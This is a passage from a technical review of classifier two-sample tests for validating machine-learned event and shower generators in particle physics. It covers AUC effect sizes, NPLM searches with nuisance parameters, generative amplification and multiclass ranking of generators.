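| Comparison | AUC, averaged over beam energies |
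|---|---|
| Recorded against recorded | 0.500 ± 0.012 |
| Gaussian generator against recorded | 0.573 ± 0.013 |
| Copula generator against recorded | 0.550 ± 0.013 |

The results differed greatly between energies, which the averages don't show. Both generators did worst near 0.3 GeV, and between 0.7 and 0.9 GeV their results were compatible with the baseline. Above 1 GeV the two performed about equally, with AUCs of 0.57 to 0.59. The Gaussian generator produced too few showers in the tails. The copula reproduces the histogram of each number by construction, so its remaining error is probably mainly in how the three numbers vary together.

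The AUCs given earlier for complete showers, about 0.60 and 0.62, were higher, even though each generated shower took its total energy and three shape parameters from a recorded one. The classifier therefore detected errors in how the energy was distributed among the crystals.

The recorded-against-recorded baseline compares random halves of the data, so it measures statistical noise but cannot reveal problems that affect both halves equally. If the detector's response drifted during the measurements, or some muons and pions passed the electron selection, both halves would contain the same mixture. Comparing early with late measurements would be a better check for drift. Physicists monitor detectors this way, and Amram and colleagues describe a version of NPLM for that purpose, with settings chosen for speed.

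### Correcting simulation to match recorded data

Geant4 is the reference in most generator tests, but it does not describe recorded data perfectly. *Calibration of electromagnetic shower features in the CMS calorimeter with machine-learning techniques* lists reasons including electronic noise, an imperfect description of the material in front of the calorimeter, inactive regions and radiation damage. A classifier trained on simulated and recorded showers would detect these differences, and weights derived from its output can correct them.

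Recorded showers aren't labelled with the particle that caused them, so the analyst first needs a pure sample. CMS uses Z bosons that decay into an electron and a positron. One of the two, the tag, must pass strict requirements. If the pair's mass is also close to that of the Z boson, the other particle, the probe, is almost certainly a real electron or positron, and CMS can study its shower without holding it to the same requirements. This method gave about 29 million probe showers in data from 2022 and the matching simulation.

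Other processes contribute about 0.1% of the selected events, and CMS leaves them out of the simulation. Omitting them is sensible for the correction but would matter in a formal test. If a classifier could recognise those events perfectly, its AUC would be 0.5005 even if the simulation were otherwise flawless. With ten million held-out showers per sample, the standard deviation of the AUC is 0.00013, so the test would reject the simulation at almost four standard deviations.

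CMS compares the two-stage reweighting described earlier with a second correction, a normalizing flow that changes a shower's features but not its weight. Unlike reweighting, the flow can move showers into regions where the simulation had none. CMS has used the flow in a measurement of Higgs bosons that decay into two photons.

To check the result, CMS passes the corrected features to the boosted decision trees that identify electrons and photons. The trees give each shower a score, and CMS compares the distributions of scores in simulation and data, which disagreed noticeably before the correction. This check is relevant to analyses because they select particles using the score, but it is less general than a new classifier two-sample test. The trees were trained to separate isolated photons from those produced inside jets, so they may be insensitive to other differences between simulation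 and data. A classifier trained to distinguish corrected simulation from data could be used to look for these differences.

### From validation to a search for new particles

The same test becomes a search when the reference sample represents the Standard Model, the established theory of particle physics, and the tested sample is recorded data. The null hypothesis is then that the Standard Model explains the data. If a fraction *s* of the recorded events comes from an unknown process with density *p*<sub>sig</sub>, then

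*p*<sub>data</sub>(*x*)/*p*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*) = 1 − *s* + *s* *p*<sub>sig</sub>(*x*)/*p*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*).

This ratio rises with *p*<sub>sig</sub>/*p*<sub>ref</sub>, the best score for separating the signal from ordinary events. An ideal classifier trained only to tell data from simulation would therefore rank events by how much they resemble the signal, even without a description of the signal.

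Either a new particle or a flaw in the simulation can make the two densities differ, so a rejection alone does not show that a new particle exists. Suppose there are 100,000 recorded events, each described by one energy, and the simulation predicts that these energies follow a falling exponential. If 100 of the events come from a new particle and fall in a narrow range where the simulation predicts 200, they add about 43 to the ideal NPLM statistic. If there is no new particle but the simulated energies are 2% too low, the statistic rises by nearly as much, about 40.

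Amram and colleagues propose looking for clues to the cause of a discrepancy where the trained classifier's density ratio departs most from 1, including in quantities that the classifier did not receive directly, such as an invariant mass. A narrow peak in mass would suggest a new particle, while an excess confined to one part of the detector would suggest a fault.

### Putting the simulation's uncertainties into the test

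Physicists usually know roughly how wrong a simulation might be. They describe each uncertainty by a nuisance parameter, ν, which affects the prediction but is not what the search is meant to find. In the example, ν = 0 could stand for the nominal energy scale and ν = ±1 for a scale 2% higher or lower. The null hypothesis then allows a family of reference distributions instead of a single one.

Amram and colleagues describe how NPLM takes this into account. They know of no other search method based on two-sample tests that does so.

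1. Simulate reference samples with different values of ν.
2. Train classifiers to separate each of these from the nominal sample. This gives the density ratio as a function of ν, which for small uncertainties has the form

 log[*p*<sub>ν</sub>(*x*)/*p*<sub>0</sub>(*x*)] ≈ ν δ<sub>1</sub>(*x*) + ½ν² δ<sub>2</sub>(*x*),

 where neural networks represent the functions δ<sub>1</sub> and δ<sub>2</sub>. If event rates also depend on ν, the ratio includes that change.
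3. Fit the recorded data twice. The first fit adjusts only ν. The second adjusts ν together with the flexible function *f* that NPLM uses to describe unexpected differences.
4. Compute the statistic from the maximum likelihoods of the two fits:

 *t* = 2 log[max<sub>*f*,ν</sub> *L*(*f*, ν) / max<sub>ν</sub> *L*(0, ν)].

In the example, if *x* is the energy divided by its nominal average, δ<sub>1</sub>(*x*) is 0.02(*x* − 1). A higher energy scale produces more events above the average and fewer below it. If the real scale is 2% higher than the simulated one, both fits can account for the difference by moving ν to about 1. The likelihoods then rise together and *t* stays small. No change of the energy scale can produce a narrow peak, so only the second fit can describe one, and *t* still rises by nearly 43.

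Usually, the likelihood also penalises values of ν that conflict with separate calibration measurements. Gavranovič and Kerševan's mock search included Gaussian penalties of this kind. If a test used only the average energy of 100,000 events, the average would have a statistical uncertainty of 0.32%, and a 2% shift would look like a deviation of 6.3 standard deviations. Including the 2% uncertainty in the energy scale through such a penalty would raise the total uncertainty to 2.02% and reduce the deviation to 1.0.

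This protection also makes the test less sensitive to new physics. A new process whose only effect was to raise the average energy by 2% would also appear as a deviation of only one standard deviation. The analyst would need a better calibration to detect it, because collecting more data would leave the energy scale just as uncertain and so would barely help.

The analyst also needs to check the null distribution by drawing toy samples at several values of ν and confirming that *t* has roughly the same distribution each time. If it does not, a p-value calculated for the nominal simulation may be too small. A cautious analyst can use the largest p-value found for any plausible ν.

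With a held-out AUC test, one could instead draw each toy sample with a randomly chosen ν, which would widen the null distribution. But the classifier would still learn the calibration error along with any signal, so the test would lose power even against a narrow peak. NPLM avoids much of this loss by fitting the known uncertainties separately.

Methods of this kind cover only errors that someone has thought to parameterise. Amram and colleagues therefore recommend two-sample tests for searches with a high-quality reference, such as searches using collisions that produce two muons. NPLM currently works best with a small number of features, and its developers are still preparing it for real LHC data.

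### Searches without a trustworthy simulation

Simulations of jets produced by the strong force are often not accurate enough for a two-sample search. Amram and colleagues call it an open question whether physicists can instead build a good enough high-dimensional reference from recorded data. CMS and ATLAS have used a less demanding method to look for new particles that decay into two jets.

The analyst chooses a window in the mass of the jet pair and assumes any signal is concentrated there. Events outside the window provide a reference sample that approximates the ordinary events inside it. A classifier then learns to distinguish the events in the window from the reference sample, using features other than the mass. If the ordinary events have the same distribution in both samples, only a signal can make the samples differ. The analyst keeps the events with the most signal-like classifier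 scores and looks for a peak in their mass distribution.

Here the classifier selects events, but the p-value comes from a separate fit to the mass distribution. Because signals are rare, even a small error in the estimate of ordinary events can dominate what the classifier learns. If the classifier's score depends on the mass, the selection can create a false peak in that distribution.

Cross-validation keeps the classifier from selecting events it was trained on, but Amram and colleagues report that random fluctuations can still grow when analysts use the same region both to define the selection and to search for a peak. The final p-value therefore needs calibration with toy samples. None of these searches has yet found a new particle.

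## Deciding whether a generator is good enough

No generator reproduces its reference exactly, so a sensitive test with enough events will reject them all. Friedman warned physicists in 2003 that such tests "nearly always reject given enough data", because null hypotheses are seldom strictly true. Diefenbacher and colleagues repeated the warning in a 2026 review for VERaiPHY, a series on validating AI in physics. They recommend measuring how large the remaining discrepancies are and where they lie. Whether a discrepancy is acceptable depends on the analysis that will use the events.

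### Effect size and significance

A p-value depends on both the size of the generator's defect and the size of the sample. The table shows the expected significance of the AUC test for three generators.

| True AUC | Held-out events per sample | Expected significance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 100 | 1.2 |
| 0.51 | 10,000 | 2.4 |
| 0.501 | 10 million | 7.7 |

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the worst generator would pass about two times out of three, and the best would fail by a wide margin. Reporting the AUC with its uncertainty avoids this misleading ranking. An AUC of 0.55 ± 0.04 could come from a nearly perfect generator or a poor one, while 0.5010 ± 0.0001 shows a real but very small difference.

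One can also state how many events are needed to detect the defect. By the power formula given earlier, the AUC test needs 10,300 held-out events per sample to detect an AUC of 0.51 with 80% power, and about a million to detect 0.501. NPLM needed about 40,000 jets to detect FlowSim's defect with a median significance of 3.

This number is useful because a measurement is also a test. If the generator's error shifts a measured value by three standard deviations, that value separates the two samples by three standard deviations. So if the best possible test cannot tell the samples apart at the size an analysis uses, the generator cannot have biased the analysis by much. In practice this is a rough guide, because a trained classifier only approximates the best test and the AUC is a weak statistic for rare defects.

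### One AUC, two analyses

Suppose each event's energy and direction are independent. In the reference, 4% of events lie above some high energy and 50% go forward. Generator A puts 2% of its events above that energy, and generator B sends 48% of its events forward. Both otherwise match the reference exactly.

If a region holds a fraction *a* of the reference events and a smaller fraction *b* of the generated ones, and nothing else differs, the ideal AUC is ½ + (*a* − *b*)/2. This gives 0.51 for both generators.

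Two analyses each have 10,000 recorded events that follow the reference. One searches for new particles by counting high-energy events, and the other measures the share of events that go forward.

| | True value | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal AUC | – | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Expected high-energy events | 400 | 200 | 400 |
| Error in the search | – | False excess of over 10σ | None |
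| Expected forward share | 50% | 50% | 48% |
| Error in the measurement | – | None | 4σ |

Each generator is adequate for one analysis but not for the other. The AUC of an ideal classifier still limits how much the two samples can differ. Any region's share of the events can differ between them by at most 2 × AUC − 1, because the ideal ROC curve is concave. An AUC of 0.51 therefore allows a difference of at most two percentage points, which is small for a region with half the events but large for one with 4%. A real classifier may have missed part of the defect, so its AUC does not guarantee this limit.

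Whether a generator is good enough also depends on the amount of recorded data. With 400 recorded events, the forward share would have a statistical uncertainty of 2.5 percentage points, and generator B's error would be less than one standard deviation.

The most direct check is to run the analysis on generated events and on fresh reference events, then compare the results. If the bias in the result is 0.3 times the statistical uncertainty, adding the two in quadrature raises the total uncertainty by only 4%. But the bias doesn't shrink with more data, so with a hundred times as much data it would be three times the statistical uncertainty.

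### The limit set by the training sample

A generator also copies some of the random fluctuations in its training sample. Suppose the true distribution is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the generator learns its mean from 100 events. The learned mean is typically off by 0.1, and the average of ten million generated events will be off by the same amount. *Uncertainties associated with GAN-generated datasets in high energy physics* (2020) states that the training sample's statistical error becomes a systematic error in the generated data.

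Other quantities can become more precise. *Forecasting Generative Amplification* (Bahl, Diefenbacher et al., 2025) fitted the mean of such a Gaussian to 1,000 events and used the fitted curve to estimate the fraction of events between 0 and 0.5. The true fraction is 19.1%. Counting the training events gives an estimate with an uncertainty of 1.2 percentage points, while the fitted curve reduces the uncertainty to 0.15 percentage points. Counting would require about 70,000 events to match this. The extra precision comes from assuming that the distribution is a Gaussian of known width.

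Physicists call this effect amplification. The equivalent sample size, *n*<sub>equiv</sub>, is the number of true events whose statistical error would equal the generator's error. The amplification factor is *G* = *n*<sub>equiv</sub>/*n*<sub>train</sub>, where *n*<sub>train</sub> is the number of training events. In the example, *G* is about 70 for the fraction between 0 and 0.5, but 1 for the mean.

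A neural network assumes much less than a Gaussian fit does, mainly that the distribution is smooth. Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2020), in *GANplifying Event Samples*, showed that this assumption can be enough for amplification in simple examples. In one example from *Modern Machine Learning for LHC Physicists* (2022), a fit to 100 events was statistically equivalent to about 500 events, and a GAN trained on 100 events was equivalent to fewer than 300. In *Calomplification* (2022), a generator trained on 1,000 Geant4 showers produced a million showers. These were no better than the training sample for coarse features such as an average, but *G* exceeded 50 for fine details of the correlations.

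These early studies needed the true distribution or a very large reference sample. Bahl and colleagues propose two methods that need neither. In the first, averaging amplification, they train an ensemble of generators and measure how much the fraction of events in a chosen region varies between them. This method cannot detect errors that all the generators share.

The second, differential amplification, is a form of classifier two-sample test. A classifier learns to separate generated events from training events, and the analyst computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the two sets of scores. For *n* and *n*<sub>train</sub> events from the same distribution, this distance averages

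0.87 √(1/*n* + 1/*n*<sub>train</sub>).

The measured distance levels off as the analyst generates more events, and *n*<sub>equiv</sub> is the *n* at which the formula gives that final distance. With 500,000 training events, a distance of 0.0041 corresponds to an *n*<sub>equiv</sub> of about 50,000. Large values of *G* are hard to measure this way because the formula gives nearly the same distance for *G* = 10 (0.00129) as for an unlimited *G* (0.00123).

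Bahl and colleagues applied both methods to flow-matching generators of top-quark pairs, and the table shows the best of these generators. In *Generative Amplification with Surrogate Monte Carlo*, Bahl, Plehn and Revelli (2026) then studied networks that learn only the probability of the hard scattering and leave the rest of the simulation unchanged. Their events contain a Z boson and one to four gluons, and the table shows regions of very high Z boson momentum for these events.

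| Network and events | Training events in region | *G*, averaging | *G*, differential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator, top pairs, all events | 500,000 | – | 0.1 |
| Generator, top pairs, mass 2–2.2 TeV | About 400 | Above 1 | 2 |
| Generator, top pairs and four jets, mass 2–2.2 TeV | About 40 | 10 | 5 or more |
| Scattering network, Z and one gluon | 3 | 20,000 | 2,670 |
| Scattering network, Z and two gluons | 4 | 165,000 | 28 |
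| Scattering network, Z and four gluons | 7 | 80,000 | 290 |

Over all events, the best top-quark generator was only as precise as a tenth of its training sample. The training events describe the well-populated regions precisely, so even small generator errors there make it worse than its training data. The sparse high-mass region has so few training events that a smooth curve fitted to them is more precise than the events themselves. Amplification is therefore most likely in the tails, provided that the true distribution is smooth there. It is not guaranteed, because the generator did worse than its training sample in the tail in one of Bahl and colleagues' tests with artificial data.

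The enormous factors for the scattering networks are uncertain because each one divides by three to seven training events, a count that could easily have been half or twice as large. The two methods also disagree by a factor of almost 6,000 for two gluons, because a network can predict the number of events in a region very well but get their distribution within it wrong. These networks also have an easier task than a generator, because they learn one smooth function from its exact values, while a generator has to infer the whole distribution from a sample of events.

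Diefenbacher and colleagues add that a network cannot learn features too fine to be visible in the training sample. They therefore accept amplification for well-understood simulation but not for recorded data, which may contain unknown features. Nobody has yet studied amplification for conditional generators, which include most shower generators.

### How many events to test

The equivalent sample size is roughly the number of events at which a test begins to detect the generator's errors. The generator will probably pass a test with far fewer events and almost certainly fail one with far more, so an analyst should choose the number of test events to suit the intended use. Passing a test with 50,000 events is not enough if a measurement needs the precision of a million, but failing a test with a million may not matter if the measurement needs the precision of only 10,000.

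By the same reasoning, there is little to gain from generating more than ten times *n*<sub>equiv</sub> events, because the total error is then only 5% above the generator's own error. The uncertainty assigned to the generated sample should never fall below that of *n*<sub>equiv</sub> true events, however many events the generator produces.

A test at the scale of a million events needs about a million fresh reference events. Diefenbacher and colleagues point out that simulating such a large sample can defeat the purpose of fast simulation. It is easier to justify for a generator that an experiment will use to make billions of events. For smaller projects, the two methods of Bahl and colleagues give an estimate without a large reference sample. Diefenbacher and colleagues leave open whether physicists can predict, before using a generator, when its bias will outweigh the statistical gain.

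### Ranking generators

Developers also use AUCs to choose between generators, although Kansal and colleagues object that separately trained classifiers give different test statistics. Krause and colleagues agree that this makes a fair comparison harder.

Each of these AUCs estimates the AUC of an ideal classifier, which depends only on the generated and reference distributions, but real classifiers fall short of it by different amounts. Suppose generator A has an ideal AUC of 0.60 because of a subtle pattern across many voxels, and generator B has an ideal AUC of 0.55 because its showers are slightly too wide. A classifier that detects all of B's defect but little of A's might give 0.55 for B and 0.53 for A, and so wrongly rank A as the better generator.

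Using the same protocol for every generator, as the CaloChallenge did, stops a developer from gaining an advantage by choosing a weaker classifier. But some defects are harder for a classifier to learn than others, so the order of the best generators still changed with the type of classifier. Small gaps in AUC may also be noise. With 20,000 held-out events per sample, each AUC has a standard deviation of 0.003, so a gap of 0.005 between two generators is too small to establish which is better.

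The other response is to train one classifier on all the generators, as the CaloChallenge also did. *GalaxyFlow* (2022) introduced this test to compare a normalizing flow with EnBiD, which uses kernel smoothing. Both turn the coarse "star particles" of a simulated galaxy into a dense catalogue of stars. An ordinary classifier test gave AUCs of 0.504 for the flow and 0.555 for EnBiD, although EnBiD's errors were clearly visible in histograms. The classifier had started to overfit almost immediately because the simulation had too few reference particles.

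The multiclass method avoids this shortage by training only on generated events, here about 48 million stars from each method. It uses the scarce reference particles only to compute the final scores, which are average log probabilities, as in the CaloChallenge.

With equal numbers of events from each generator, an ideal classifier assigns generator *i* the probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*)/Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *p*<sub>*j*</sub>(*x*). The denominator is the same for every generator, so it cancels when one subtracts two scores:

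score<sub>1</sub> − score<sub>2</sub> = average of log[*p*<sub>1</sub>(*x*)/*p*<sub>2</sub>(*x*)] over reference events.

Generator 1's score minus generator 2's is the log likelihood ratio per event between them. Its expected value is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the reference from generator 2 minus its divergence from generator 1, so the generator with the higher score is closer to the reference by that measure. In *GalaxyFlow*, the flow scored −0.683 ± 0.003 and EnBiD −0.724 ± 0.003. If the 241,206 test particles are independent, the difference of 0.041 per particle adds up to a log likelihood ratio of about 10,000.

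The score can also rank generators whose AUCs are all close to 1. But it cannot show whether any of them is good, because subtracting two scores removes everything the generators have in common. *The Interplay of Machine Learning--based Resonant Anomaly Detection Methods* (2023) compared four models of ordinary collisions this way. Averaged over 100 trainings, their scores agreed within the uncertainties, which would also happen if all four were equally bad.

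The method is also unreliable in any region that every generator leaves out, because the classifier has no training events there and its output for reference events is arbitrary. In addition, the score drops only slightly when a generator produces events where the reference has none. A generator that puts 1% of its events in such regions, and is otherwise perfect, scores only 0.01 below a perfect one, because its density is 1% too low everywhere else.

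Very similar generators are also hard to rank. Krause and colleagues tested their multiclass classifiers on held-out generated showers. The classifiers could not reliably separate two distilled versions of CaloScore on either electron dataset, so their ranking of the two means little.

### What to report

Readers can judge a classifier test only if they know how the analyst carried it out. A report should state:

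- the origin of both samples, and how many events the analyst used to train the generator, train the classifier, choose its final state and compute the score
- the features, with any thresholds, rounding and scaling, and the distribution of incident energies or other inputs
- the classifier's architecture and training procedure, the number of trainings, and how the analyst combined them
- the statistic, and whether its null distribution comes from a formula, permutations or toy samples
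- the results of the two controls, one comparing two reference samples and the other a reference sample with a deliberately distorted copy
- the effect size and its uncertainty from the finite number of held-out events, separate from the spread over trainings
- where the discrepancy lies, and how much it biases the intended analysis.

In a hypothetical test of a photon-shower generator, the classifier's AUC was 0.510 ± 0.002 on 50,000 held-out showers per source, or 5.5 standard deviations above chance. The AUC was 0.501 ± 0.002 when the classifier compared two Geant4 samples, and it detected a deliberate 1% shift in energy. Most of the discrepancy between the generator and Geant4 was in showers that start late. Replacing Geant4 with the generator changed the average reconstructed photon energy by 0.05%, well below the calibration uncertainty of 0.3%. The generator clearly fails the test,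 but a physicist who needs only the average photon energy could still use it.
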